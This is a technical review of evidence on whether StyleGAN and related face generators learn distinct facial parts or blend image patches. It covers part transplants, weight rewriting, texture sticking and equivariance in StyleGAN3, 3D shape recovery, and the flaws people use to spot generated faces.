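The most relevant study for faces is by He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), who introduced a method called CASL in *CASL: Concept-Aligned Sparse Latents for Interpreting Diffusion Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders on diffusion models for several datasets, including FFHQ. They argue that features found without labels are hard to match to concepts, because a smile changes the mouth, cheeks, eyes and overall shape of the face together. They therefore used about 1,000 real images per concept to learn which features mattered, changed those features, and calculated

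precision = average change in the target attribute / average change in the other attributes

The precision was 4.47 for smiling but only 1.06 for "big nose", so an edit meant to enlarge the nose changed the nose score barely more than it changed the average unrelated attribute's score. Five other editing methods did slightly worse on noses, scoring between 0.79 and 1.04. Wu and colleagues also failed to find a single channel for "big nose" in StyleGAN2. Two very different generators gave similar results, but both studies relied on attribute classifiers. A classifier that associates big noses with age or gender could make a precise edit look imprecise.

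*SCOUT* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a face-recognition network, changes one feature at a time, and reconstructs the face. These edits show what information the recognition network uses, which may differ from the variables a generator uses to draw a face.

No one appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a StyleGAN face generator. The experiment would be fairly simple, since StyleGAN2 makes each face in a single pass and can supply unlimited activations. Researchers could look for features that are active on the chin, strengthen or remove them on new faces, and measure how much the mouth and jaw change. Repeating this with features active on arbitrary areas of skin would show whether the generator handles the chin as a distinct part or like any other area of the face.

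## Transplanting and recombining parts between faces

Suppose a program moves the mouth of someone facing the camera in warm light onto a face turned left in cool light. If it copies the pixels, the lips will still face forwards and the skin around them will be the wrong colour. A generator with variables for mouths, and for how mouths relate to the rest of a face, should draw the mouth at the new angle and in the new light.

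A transplanted mouth has to fit its new face and still resemble the donor's. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, since pasting in the donor's pixels preserves the mouth exactly and leaving the face unedited keeps a mouth that already fits.

### Pasting activations instead of pixels

Suzuki, Koyama and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Controllable Image Synthesis with Internal Representation Collaging*, did the pasting inside the generator. Their program runs the generator on two or more latent codes, stops at a chosen layer and mixes the feature maps:

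F′ = M₀ ⊙ F₀ + M₁ ⊙ U₁(F₁) + …

F₀ holds the feature maps of the face to be edited, and F₁ holds those of a donor face. The masks M give the weight of each face at each position, and these weights add up to 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. U can shift the donor's maps horizontally or vertically. The remaining layers then run on the mixture, and the program can repeat the paste at later layers.

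Using a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, the researchers combined activations from different faces to put one face's eyes and another's mouth into a third. When they made similar collages from pixels, the areas around the joins were deformed or blurry, even after Poisson blending, a standard method that adjusts a pasted piece's colours to match its surroundings. The activation collages had no such artifacts. The evidence for faces consists of example images, so it doesn't show how often the method fails.

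Later convolutions could have smoothed the join without any knowledge of mouths. After a paste on the 32×32 grid, five larger grids remain, each with two convolutions. They can carry information across about

2/64 + 2/128 + 2/256 + 2/512 + 2/1024 ≈ 6%

of the image's width. That is enough to mend an edge but not to turn a nose towards a different side.

Collins and colleagues found this kind of failure when they tested the method. If the two heads faced slightly different directions, pasting activations on grids up to 32×32 or 64×64 left the nose misaligned. A seamless join is therefore weak evidence that a generator has learned parts, and it would be better evidence if the transplanted mouth or nose turned to match its new head.

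### Transferring a mouth through the style channels

Collins and colleagues' own method doesn't paste anything at a particular position. For each style channel c, it moves the target face's value towards the donor's:

s′(c) = s(target, c) + q(c) · [s(donor, c) − s(target, c)]

Channel c keeps the target's value if q(c) is 0 and takes the donor's if q(c) is 1. To transfer a mouth, the program ranks channels by the share of their activation that falls inside the mouth cluster from the researchers' k-means analysis, then switches the highest-ranked first. It ignores channels with a share below about 10%. A channel with 60% of its activation inside the cluster adds 0.4 to a running total for effects elsewhere, and the program stops when that total reaches a fixed limit.

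Collins and colleagues edited 50,000 faces from the original StyleGAN and averaged the colour change at each pixel. Eye and mouth transfers mostly changed the intended area. Nose transfers also changed other parts of the face slightly.

In these transfers, only scale factors pass from the donor to the target, and each applies equally across a whole feature map. This leaves no join to smooth, so smoothing can't explain the transfers. The target's feature maps still largely determine where the mouth goes.

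The drawback is that the result may not closely resemble the donor's part. The researchers say their method doesn't always copy a part faithfully, and they give windows in generated bedrooms as an example. They didn't measure how closely a transferred mouth resembled the donor's. As with the church doors, the generator may also still be using a flexible form of patch compositing.

FID is little help in judging the results. It rose from 4.4 for unedited faces to 5.4 for both the style-channel transfers and the activation collages, even though the collages had misaligned noses. *Retrieve in Style* (Chong, Chu and colleagues, 2021) later extended part transfer to hair, pose and real photographs.

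In an earlier study, *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) made such hybrids by swapping groups of channels between pairs of faces from another GAN, then mapped the average change at each pixel. They call a swap faithful if the generator could have produced the resulting images from ordinary latent codes. An unfaithful swap may produce an artifact or a combination that the generator would never make by itself.

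Besserve and colleagues also argue that separate internal mechanisms don't have to be statistically independent. Skin and hair colour are correlated in the population, but a generator could still control them separately. A transplant can reveal this separation even if the generator's ordinary faces never show it.

### Repairing crude collages

Chai, Wulff and Isola (2021), in *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs*, made collages from pixels and tested whether a generator could turn them into coherent faces. Their method has four steps:

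1. Generate images from random latent codes, hide random areas, and train an encoder to predict the code from what remains. The generator's weights stay fixed.
2. Use a segmentation network to cut the background, skin, eyes, mouth, nose and hair from different generated faces.
3. Stack the pieces into a crude face, with all its seams, gaps and misalignments.
4. Run the encoder on the collage, then run the generator on the predicted code.

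The encoder never trained on collages. It receives a mask of the missing pixels, but no information about which piece came from which face. The researchers calculated FID for 50,000 images of each kind:

| Images | StyleGAN2, FFHQ | Progressive GAN, celebrity portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated faces | 2.86 | 10.43 |
| Generated faces after encoding and regenerating | 6.27 | 12.38 |
| Raw collages | 92.15 | 81.82 |
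| Collages after Poisson blending | 36.54 | 53.76 |
| Collages after encoding and regenerating | 24.09 | 17.41 |

The generator and encoder together made more realistic faces than Poisson blending did, but the repaired collages were less varied than ordinary StyleGAN2 faces. Coverage, which measures how much of the variety in real photographs the generated images capture, was 0.74 for the repaired collages and 0.90 for ordinary StyleGAN2 faces. The repair probably works partly by replacing unusual combinations with more typical faces.

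Realism is also partly guaranteed, because any code that the encoder predicts for Progressive GAN produces an ordinary Progressive GAN face, whether or not it resembles the collage. A program that returned the training photograph closest to the collage would score well on realism too. How much of each piece the output preserves is therefore more informative than how realistic it looks.

Chai and colleagues measured the average pixel difference between each collage and its repaired version, which was 0.28 for StyleGAN2 and 0.24 for Progressive GAN. These numbers would be more informative if compared with the difference between each collage and its closest training photograph. If the repaired faces were much closer to the collages than those photographs were, the generators could not have produced them by retrieving training photographs.

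An experiment on living rooms gives some evidence that parts are preserved when images are combined. The researchers pasted part of one room, such as its white windows, into an image of a second room and ran the result through the encoder and generator. Over 500 examples, the new images matched both the pasted part and the rest of the second room better than images made by averaging the two rooms' latent codes.

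Chai and colleagues also made collages from regions that people had selected by hand without following object boundaries, and the generator still blended them into coherent images. As with the random shapes that a segmenter learned to find, success with these arbitrary regions makes success with a mouth weaker evidence that the generator has a mouth variable.

### How much of the repair the encoder does

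An encoder trained on thousands of coherent images could correct a collage before the generator receives any code. To separate the two contributions, Chai and colleagues also searched for the latent code directly, adjusting it until the generator's output matched the collage. They used 200 collages made from photographs of churches. Density measures how close the results are to real photographs, and higher is better:

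| Generator | How the program found the code | Pixel error | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | Direct search | 0.23 | 1.04 |
| Progressive GAN | Encoder | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| StyleGAN2 | Direct search | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| StyleGAN2 | Encoder | 0.36 | 1.86 |

With Progressive GAN, direct search gave results that were closer to the collages and more realistic by this measure than the encoder's. With StyleGAN2, direct search also reproduced the collages more closely, but its images were much less realistic.

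The encoder's design also mattered for faces. On 200 face collages, Chai and colleagues' StyleGAN encoder reached a density of 1.21, compared with 0.52 and 0.44 for two other encoders used with StyleGAN generators. Direct search with Image2StyleGAN, which had found codes for cats and cars in a face generator, reached only 0.20.

So StyleGAN doesn't turn every collage into a plausible face. Its more flexible latent spaces include codes for implausible images, and a good encoder avoids them. The repaired collages are therefore evidence about the generator and encoder together. Progressive GAN's results are better evidence about a generator alone.

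### Which parts vary independently

Chai and colleagues then tested whether replacing one part of a face changes the others. They took a face, replaced its mouth with the same region from 20 other generated faces in turn, and ran each collage through the encoder and generator. They measured how much the pixels outside the mouth varied across the 20 results, and repeated the procedure 100 times for each part.

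In StyleGAN, the variation outside the replaced part was 0.024 for ears, 0.045 for mouths, 0.062 for eyes and 0.065 for noses. It was higher for hair (0.140), the background (0.148) and skin (0.248). The researchers suggest that skin scored highest because it reflects the lighting, which affects the whole image.

Transplanting noses thus caused more changes elsewhere than transplanting mouths did, as in Collins and colleagues' transfers. In Progressive GAN, however, the order was reversed, with scores of 0.030 for noses and 0.038 for mouths, so the pattern does not hold for all face generators.

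Size could explain much of the difference between small and large parts, because replacing a nose changes far fewer of the encoder's input pixels than replacing all the skin. As with the probes, a fairer test would compare each part with an arbitrary region of the same size.

### Rewriting a rule in the weights

The transplants so far change one face at a time. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, changed the generator's weights, so that one edit affects every face it makes. They treat a convolutional layer as a memory. At each position, the layer receives a list of activations k, called a key, and its weights W turn that key into a value v, a 3×3 pattern of activations for the next layer:

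v = W·k

Similar places in different images, such as the tops of towers, tend to have similar keys. To add open-mouthed smiles, a user copies one from a generated face, pastes it onto another, and marks the mouths of a few more faces. The program then looks for new weights that produce the smile from the mouth's key k\* while changing the layer's other outputs as little as possible. For a purely linear layer, the solution is

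W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C records how the keys vary together across ordinary images, and Λ sets how much each output changes. The edit affects a key only to the extent that the key has a component along the single direction C⁻¹k\*. Because StyleGAN2's layers are not purely linear, the program keeps this direction fixed and finds Λ by gradual adjustment.

The researchers applied the smile edit to 10,000 faces from an FFHQ StyleGAN2 and compared it with other methods. The middle column below gives the perceptual change outside the mouth. For the last column, people made 1,000 judgments of which of two versions of a face looked more realistic:

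| Method | Smiling faces | Change outside the mouth | Preferred to the rewritten model's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.4% | – | 50.9% |
| Rewriting one direction of one layer | 84.4% | 0.04 | – |
| Retraining all the weights on the examples | 85.8% | 0.40 | 8.7% |
| Warping the smile and pasting its pixels | 94.8% | 0.32 | 9.8% |

The last row comes closest to a direct comparison between the rewritten model and a collage program, which matched points between faces, warped the copied smile to fit each one, and pasted it in. The program produced more smiles, but people usually found the rewritten model's faces more realistic.

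The contest favoured the rewritten model in one respect, because its share of smiling faces rose by only six percentage points, so many of its faces may have changed very little and been easy to mistake for unedited ones. The generator could already draw open-mouthed smiles before the edit, so the result shows that a small change in the weights can make them more common, but not that it can enable the generator to draw a new kind of mouth.

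Other edits suggest that these rules are smaller than whole objects. An edit that removed one pair of earrings also worked on many other types. An edit that removed glasses erased most of the frames and restored most of the face behind them, but on some faces it left the side arms and the distortion from the lenses. If one variable had controlled the whole pair of glasses, all of these should have disappeared together.

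Bau and colleagues also ran a control for smoothing by later layers. They kept a small patch of a layer's feature maps, set everything around it to zero, and ran the remaining layers. Patches from the middle layers of StyleGAN2 models of churches and kitchens usually still produced the same object, which the later layers could not have inferred from the zeroed surroundings.

This result makes the generator look somewhat like a patch compositor, though it combines learned patterns of activations instead of pieces of photographs. The generator also has to coordinate these patterns across distant parts of the image. When researchers added windows to kitchens generated by a Progressive GAN, reflections appeared on the tables. Bau and colleagues then changed one direction in one layer so that adding windows weakened the reflections instead. A comparable test on faces might check whether moving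 a light source also moves the highlights in the eyes.

### A generator built from parts

StyleGAN has no convenient latent code for each part of the face, so Shi, Yang and colleagues (2021) redesigned it in *SemanticStyleGAN* to provide one. Their generator has a separate small network for each part, such as the eyes, mouth or hair. Each network has its own codes for shape and texture, and all the networks share a code for coarse structure such as pose.

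The network for part k produces feature maps f(k) and a score d(k) at each position, which works like depth and determines which part is in front. The generator combines them as

m(k) = exp(d(k)) / [exp(d(1)) + exp(d(2)) + …]

f = m(1) ⊙ f(1) + m(2) ⊙ f(2) + …

If hair scores 2 at some position, skin scores 0 and all other parts score far below 0, hair supplies 88% of the features there. A final network turns the combined features into a portrait. The discriminator receives the image and a map of its parts, so the generator has to learn the labelled regions as well as realistic faces.

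Swapping the mouth codes of two faces swaps their mouths. The hair network also draws the hair hidden behind the face. But the parts aren't completely separate, because the shared code also carries some information about expression and hair.

When both were trained on the same 28,000 celebrity portraits at 256×256, SemanticStyleGAN had a worse FID than StyleGAN2 (6.42 compared with 4.45). Learning to produce the part maps is a more likely cause of this loss in quality than using separate codes, because a generator trained on the same maps without separate codes scored 7.50.

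Shi and colleagues justify their design by pointing to StyleGAN2 edits that change unrelated areas. When they used InterFaceGAN's method to make people bald, the StyleGAN2 edits kept raising the baldness score by ageing the face, while the SemanticStyleGAN edits stopped once the hair was gone. Much of this advantage came from their choosing by hand which part codes the edit could change. They also tried InterFaceGAN's method on StyleGAN2's style channels and still found changes in other areas, though they show only example images.

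The need for this design is evidence that an ordinary StyleGAN doesn't have a separate code for each part, though it may still have variables that control parts. *StyleFusion* (2021) left a trained StyleGAN unchanged and trained an additional network to combine the style channels of several faces, so that each face controlled one region. The ordinary generator can therefore use separate instructions for different regions, but finding them takes extra training.

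### Combinations absent from the training photographs

Transferring parts between typical faces may only recreate combinations the generator has already learned. *Controllable Face Synthesis with Semantic Latent Diffusion Models* notes, for example, that in face datasets people with light eyes usually have blonde hair, which makes it harder to control the two separately. A stricter test would use combinations missing from the training data.

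Bau and colleagues created several unfamiliar combinations. They copied a rider's helmet, pasted it onto one horse and marked the heads of a few others. After they used these examples to rewrite StyleGAN2, it put hats on horses in many poses, although its training photographs included no horses wearing hats. In a church generator, replacing domes with trees changed 48.7% of dome pixels correctly, compared with 92.0% when they replaced domes with spires. The unfamiliar combination was harder, though the segmentation network that scored the results may also have had trouble recognising trees on towers.

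In these experiments, a person supplied the new combination. Whether a GAN produces new combinations by itself seems to depend on how varied its training set is. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, trained GANs and another type of generator on simple images that contained only certain combinations of features such as shape and colour. The models memorised the combinations when the training set had about 20, but also produced new ones when it had about 80. *Multilinear Latent Conditioning for Generating Unseen Attribute Combinations* (2020) cites this work as showing that GANs can't generate unseen combinations, but that was true only of the less varied training sets.

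New combinations of parts are not enough to rule out patch compositing, because a photofit kit can put any mouth on any face. It would be more informative to withhold a combination of part and pose from training. Researchers could remove every FFHQ photograph of a turned head with an open mouth, train StyleGAN2 on the rest, and then transfer an open mouth from a forward-facing person to a turned head. A patch compositor would have no open mouth at the right angle to copy, but a generator with separate variables for pose and mouth opening might still draw one. The test would need large head turns, because a program that warps photographs before blending them could probably handle small ones.

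## What the generator's mistakes and its handling of position show

One of StyleGAN's most informative mistakes appears when a generated head turns. In the original 2018 version, the teeth could stay aligned with the camera while the rest of the face turned away. In the videos that Karras and colleagues released with StyleGAN2 in 2019, eyes could similarly stay in one place and then jump to another instead of moving smoothly across the image.

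Patch compositing could explain this mistake, and so could a generator that had learned to draw teeth separately at each place on the grid. A compositing program with a stock of mouths cut from aligned photographs might keep using one mouth until it no longer fitted, then switch to the next. Later work on how StyleGAN handles position supports learned drawing more than compositing.

### Details that stick to the frame

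Karras and colleagues initially blamed progressive growing, in which the original StyleGAN was trained on successively larger grids. Each grid size had to serve as the final output for a while, so its layers learned to produce detail as fine as the grid allowed. They thought this excess of fine detail made it hard for features to move by a fraction of a grid cell. StyleGAN2 doesn't use progressive growing, and its intermediate feature maps are visibly smoother.

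This didn't fully solve the problem. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, the paper that introduced StyleGAN3, showed that StyleGAN2's hair, fur and skin texture often stayed at the same pixels while the head moved. They called this texture sticking and demonstrated it in two ways:

- They averaged images made from slightly different latent codes. If all the details had moved together, the average would have been evenly blurred, but much of the fur stayed sharp.
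- They took the same short column of pixels from each image in an interpolation and placed the columns side by side. Moving hairs should have traced changing paths, but StyleGAN2's hairs mostly made horizontal streaks.

The researchers concluded that StyleGAN2's coarse features mainly control whether a fine detail is present, not its exact position. In a model that generates beaches, details tended to fade in while the viewpoint barely changed.

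Pixel blending would make features fade in and out, but the fading here was probably a side effect of StyleGAN2's design. When the researchers trained StyleGAN3, which has different signal processing, on the same beach photographs, its interpolations had plenty of apparent movement and rotation. The videos use hand-picked examples, so they don't show how common either behaviour is.

### How a network can work out where a pixel is

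The researchers traced much of the sticking to aliasing, an error that occurs when a grid is too coarse for the pattern it records. If a wave repeats nine times across a grid of ten columns, the ten recorded values are the same as those of a wave that repeats once. When the real wave moves right by 1% of the grid's width, the recorded wave moves left by 9%, so fine detail no longer moves with the object it belongs to.

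Two operations in StyleGAN2 cause aliasing. Enlarging a feature map leaves faint traces of the old grid, and the nonlinear step creates edges too sharp for the new grid to represent.

The traces also reveal each pixel's position. If a program enlarges a 4×4 grid to 8×8 by repeating every value, later layers can distinguish odd columns from even ones. Each further enlargement adds another distinction. With four starting columns, eight enlargements are enough to identify all 1,024 columns of the finished image (4 × 2⁸). StyleGAN2's interpolation leaves fainter traces than simple repetition does, but training can amplify them.

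The edges of the image are another source of position information. A 3×3 convolution at the edge of a grid needs values from outside the grid, and StyleGAN2 uses zeros for these (zero padding). If every cell in the grid holds 1 and every weight is 1, the convolution gives 9 in the middle, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners. Each further convolution spreads this difference towards the centre.

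Researchers first found the effect in image classifiers. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) reported that position was much harder to read from a classifier without zero padding. In *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues concluded that such networks can't encode absolute position at all without padding.

In *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) filled StyleGAN2's constant 4×4 grid with a single repeated number, which removed the position information the grid normally supplies. The images still had structured borders when the generator used padding, but without it, one colour or repeating pattern covered the whole image.

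They also trained face generators without padding. StyleGAN2's FID rose only from 5.68 to 6.13, probably because its learned constant still supplied information about position. But for Progressive GAN, the measured difference between generated and real images roughly doubled, from 4.1 to 8.5, and the faces lost their structure. Giving it explicit coordinates brought the difference down to 5.7 and restored the structure. Progressive GAN therefore seems to arrange facial parts at least partly by their place in the frame, not just by their relation to one another.

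### Removing the pixel grid from StyleGAN3

The aim of StyleGAN3 was equivariance. For a layer f and a shift T, this means

f(T(x)) = T(f(x))

An ordinary convolution satisfies this for shifts of whole grid cells, apart from its edges. Karras and colleagues wanted it to hold for fractions of a cell and throughout the generator. They made five main changes:

- They replaced the learned constant with a set of smooth waves, which the generator can shift and rotate according to w.
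- They removed the random noise inputs.
- They extended each feature map about ten pixels beyond the picture, to keep the effects of the border out of it.
- They used stronger filters to remove detail that a grid is too coarse to record.
- They temporarily doubled the grid's resolution for each nonlinear step, then filtered the result and reduced it again.

To test the design, they shifted the input waves and compared the result with a shifted copy of the original image. The score is

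10 · log₁₀(I² / average squared difference)

where I is the full range of pixel values. They also built a version, StyleGAN3-R, that is equivariant to rotation, and tested it in the same way. For FFHQ at 1024×1024, the results were:

| Generator | FID | Shift score | Rotation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, with waves as input | 2.70 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| StyleGAN3-T | 2.79 | 61.2 | 13.8 |
| StyleGAN3-R | 3.07 | 64.8 | 46.6 |

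When the researchers shifted each generator's input, StyleGAN3's images shifted with it, but StyleGAN2's deteriorated badly. StyleGAN2's shift score of 13.6 corresponds to a typical error of 21% of the brightness range, and StyleGAN3's score of 61.2 to less than 0.1%. The two models have similar FID scores, which measure how closely generated images resemble real ones as a group, so a generator can make realistic faces without tying details to fixed pixel positions.

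With 15.8 million parameters, StyleGAN3-R has about half as much room as StyleGAN2 to store pieces of photographs. Its convolutions are one pixel wide, so information passes between pixels only when the network enlarges or reduces the feature maps.

### Coordinates that follow the face

Karras and colleagues also compared the feature maps of StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. StyleGAN2's maps all seemed to record how strongly something was present, while some of StyleGAN3's appeared to record phase, or how far along a repeating wave each point is. They interpreted the phase maps as a coordinate system that the network uses to attach details to the surface of an object.

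StyleGAN3 can shift and rotate its input waves only within the plane of the picture. So to keep a freckle on the same part of a cheek as the head turns sideways, later layers have to produce coordinates that bend with the face.

The only evidence for this interpretation is example feature maps, with no interventions. Researchers could test it by distorting one of these maps and checking whether freckles and hairs move accordingly.

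These coordinates resemble the "addresses" that Tritrong and colleagues' segmenters seemed to use, and also the matching points in Vetter and Troje's blending method. Neither the addresses nor the matching points require a variable for mouths.

Karras and colleagues acknowledged that teeth in StyleGAN3 still didn't move correctly when the head turned. They suspected that the discriminator, which they had not redesigned, favoured images with front teeth at certain pixels. The alignment of faces in FFHQ could encourage this. The persistence of the error is therefore weak evidence that the generator stores copied mouths.

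### An eye or a place in the frame

Position was a confound for probes, and it also complicates the evidence from StyleGAN2's style channels, as texture sticking shows: fine details tend to stay at the same pixel coordinates when the face moves. Because FFHQ faces are aligned, a channel that changes the eyes on every face might only represent what usually appears at two places in the image.

StyleGAN2's low shift score shows that its output depends heavily on absolute position, but doesn't show whether it learns facial parts or blends photographs. A generator could use the frame to place a face and still have variables for eyes. Tritrong and colleagues also showed, using random shapes, that at least some of StyleGAN2's activations track the face itself.

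NVIDIA's unaligned version of FFHQ is a better test. Karras and colleagues made it by shifting each crop at random, with a standard deviation of 20% of its width and height, and leaving tilted heads tilted. StyleGAN2 reached an FID of 3.79 on these photographs, compared with 3.67 for StyleGAN3-T. StyleGAN2 can evidently draw faces well when the eyes don't have a standard position.

FID doesn't measure how the unaligned model handles faces in different positions. Researchers could investigate this by repeating Wu and colleagues' search for local style channels on that model. If some channels changed the eyes wherever the face was, those channels could not simply represent a place in the frame.

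The generator's variables might still represent places on the face rather than parts such as eyes. Karras and colleagues gave StyleGAN3 portraits expressions such as "angry face" and "kissing face" while the head moved, and the hair and skin moved with the head. A variable for the area on either side of the bridge of the nose could produce many of the same edits as a variable for eyes. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to produce an eye somewhere unusual, such as on a cheek, as Bau and colleagues did when they added doors to new places on churches.

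### Eyes and earrings that don't match

In other mistakes, parts of the face that should match do not. In *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights*, Hu, Li and Lyu (2020) examined the bright reflections on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. In a typical portrait, both eyes face the same distant lights and windows, so the reflections in the two eyes should have nearly the same shape.

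Their program finds the reflections in each eye, moves one set on top of the other and calculates the IoU. FFHQ photographs generally had high scores and StyleGAN2 faces low ones. In the generated faces, the reflections could differ between the eyes in number, shape or position. The researchers reported a clear separation between the two groups' scores but no accuracy figure. Their method can also fail on real photographs, for example when a light is close to the face or visible to only one eye.

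Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Eyes Tell All*, examined pupils, which should look circular, or elliptical when seen at an angle. They fitted an ellipse to each pupil in 1,600 FFHQ photographs and 1,600 StyleGAN2 faces, then compared the ellipse with the pupil's outline. The generated faces often had irregular pupils, and the two pupils of one face could have very different shapes. The area under the ROC curve was 0.91, so a randomly chosen real face would have more regular pupils than a randomly chosen generated one about 91% of the time. Real pupils can also look irregular because of disease, poor lighting or objects in front of the eye.

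Mismatched reflections in a face's two eyes, like mismatched eye colours, could come from combining two photographs or from a generator that has learned to draw eyes but not to match them. Both eyes depend on the same latent vector, w, which makes matching possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Irregular pupils are harder to explain by copying. Nearly all the pupils in FFHQ are regular, so an eye copied whole from one of its photographs would usually have a regular pupil. A generator that combined pieces of photographs would be likely to produce irregular pupils only if the pieces were smaller than a pupil and didn't fit together.

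StyleGAN2's random noise is another possible cause of irregular pupils, since it differs between the two eyes. But Guo and colleagues also show irregular pupils from StyleGAN3, which has no noise inputs, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

Larger mismatches have become less common. *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (2022), a survey, describes missing reflections and ones reduced to a white blob in earlier GAN faces, and says that StyleGAN2 largely corrected this. Hu and colleagues say that StyleGAN2 also largely corrected the original StyleGAN's mismatched eye colours. Irises of different colours probably give the discriminator a stronger signal than a few mismatched pixels of reflected light, which may be why training corrected the colours first.

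Earring errors have been measured less. *Capturing variability in children's faces* generated 50,000 StyleGAN2 faces at ψ = 0.75 and reported occasional misshapen earrings, but not how often they occurred. Earrings are probably hard to match because hair or a turned head often hides one of them, which leaves the discriminator few photographs from which to learn that they usually come in pairs. This would lead to unmatched earrings whether or not the generator had a variable for earrings.

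### Shape and lighting across the whole face

StyleGAN2 is better at coordinating large-scale shape and lighting. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Do 2D GANs Know 3D Shape?*, used it to reconstruct three-dimensional faces, although it had trained only on flat images. Their method, GAN2Shape, has four steps:

1. Start with a generated face and assume that the head is an ellipsoid, roughly the shape of an egg.
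2. Render this crude head from different angles and under different lights, which produces distorted faces.
3. Train an encoder to find latent codes that reproduce the changes in angle and light. StyleGAN2 then generates more natural versions of the distorted faces.
4. Find the single 3D shape that best explains all these versions, and repeat the process with that shape in place of the ellipsoid.

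The brightness of each point in the rendering is

a · (k₁ + k₂ · max(0, l·n))

Here a is the albedo, the surface's colour without shading, l is the direction of the light, and n is the direction the surface faces. k₁ sets the strength of the background light, and k₂ sets the strength of the directional light. If StyleGAN2 had turned the nose one way and the cheeks another, no single shape would have fitted its images well.

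Pan and colleagues tested the method on 500 faces with known depths:

| Method | Depth error (×10⁻²) |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the true depths | 0.419 |
| GAN2Shape | 0.756 |
| Unsup3d, which learns from images without a pretrained GAN | 0.807 |
| GAN2Shape, starting from a flat surface | 1.021 |
| Using the average true depth for every face | 1.978 |

The flat start shows how much the method depends on the ellipsoid. Part of the 3D information comes from the renderer, and Unsup3d did nearly as well without StyleGAN2. Both results relied on the assumption that faces are symmetrical. Without it, GAN2Shape's error was 1.023 and Unsup3d's was 1.334, which is better evidence that StyleGAN2 itself contributed some of the 3D information.

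StyleGAN2 doesn't keep a head perfectly rigid as it turns it, and the person's identity changes somewhat. The researchers turned 100 faces through 40 degrees and used a face-recognition network to measure how much their identity changed. On the network's scale, which is also in degrees, the average change was 39.9 for faces that the GAN turned and 28.9 for renderings of the recovered 3D shapes.

Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, found a more direct route to this kind of information, though in a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms. They searched W+ for an offset d such that

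G(w + d) = a depth map of the scene in G(w)

The same offset worked for every scene. Other offsets produced maps of albedo, shading and surface normals (the directions that surfaces face). The researchers left the generator's weights unchanged and used existing vision networks to guide the search for each offset, typically with about 2,000 generated scenes.

W+ is flexible enough to make a face generator draw cars, but this matters less here because the same offset has to work for all scenes, so it can't store each scene's depth. The researchers searched for albedo and shading separately, yet multiplying the two maps approximately reproduced the original image, as it should.

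The accuracy scores are less convincing. The depth maps had an error of 0.102, compared with 0.124 for the best alternative tested. But the researchers measured this error against the output of ZoeDepth, the same network that had guided the search, which gave StyleGAN an advantage.

As a control, the researchers looked for an offset that swaps the left and right halves of the picture, and found none. This rules out the idea that every transformation has an offset. However, a swap moves information across the whole image, while a depth map keeps every object in place. A stricter control would use an arbitrary map that also keeps objects in place but has no physical meaning.

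*Generative Models* (2023) extended this work to other kinds of generator. It recovered surface normals, depth, albedo and shading from GANs, a diffusion model and an autoregressive model by training small additions to their weights. Information about shape and light therefore isn't unique to StyleGAN, although the added weights may have supplied some of this information.

These results are strong evidence against simple pixel blending, which cannot turn a nose or light a cheek from a new direction. They are weaker evidence that the generator learns separate facial parts, because a morphable model also separates shape from surface colour without needing a variable for the mouth.

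### The errors people still notice

People now find StyleGAN3 faces hard to detect, even though some still have visible flaws. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested 283 people with exceptional face-recognition skills and 381 typical participants. Without training, both groups did worse than they would have by guessing. The exceptional group correctly identified 41% of the StyleGAN3 faces and the typical group 31%, according to Bug's *Kako brzo i lako naučiti prepoznati generirana lica*.

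Five minutes of training in spotting misplaced teeth, odd hairlines, and misshapen or mismatched ears and earrings raised the figures to 64% and 51%. These flaws must be common enough in StyleGAN3 faces to be useful clues, although we can't tell from the percentages which ones helped most. Some of the improvement could also come from people becoming more suspicious of every face, including real ones.

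The training helped both groups equally. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* therefore suggests that people with exceptional skills may use different cues, rather than simply being better at spotting rendering errors.

A 2026 study led by Amy Dawel took the opposite approach. Macdonald (2026) reports in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* that Dawel's team trained people to ignore flaws such as malformed ears and look for six qualities of the whole face, including symmetry and a lack of distinctiveness. The trainees' ability to spot AI faces almost doubled. The university's announcement, Jean's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, shows examples made with StyleGAN3.

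Dawel pointed out that fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws. The researchers who generated children's faces also discarded images with irregular features. The StyleGAN faces people encounter therefore probably have fewer misplaced teeth and mismatched earrings than the generator's unfiltered output.
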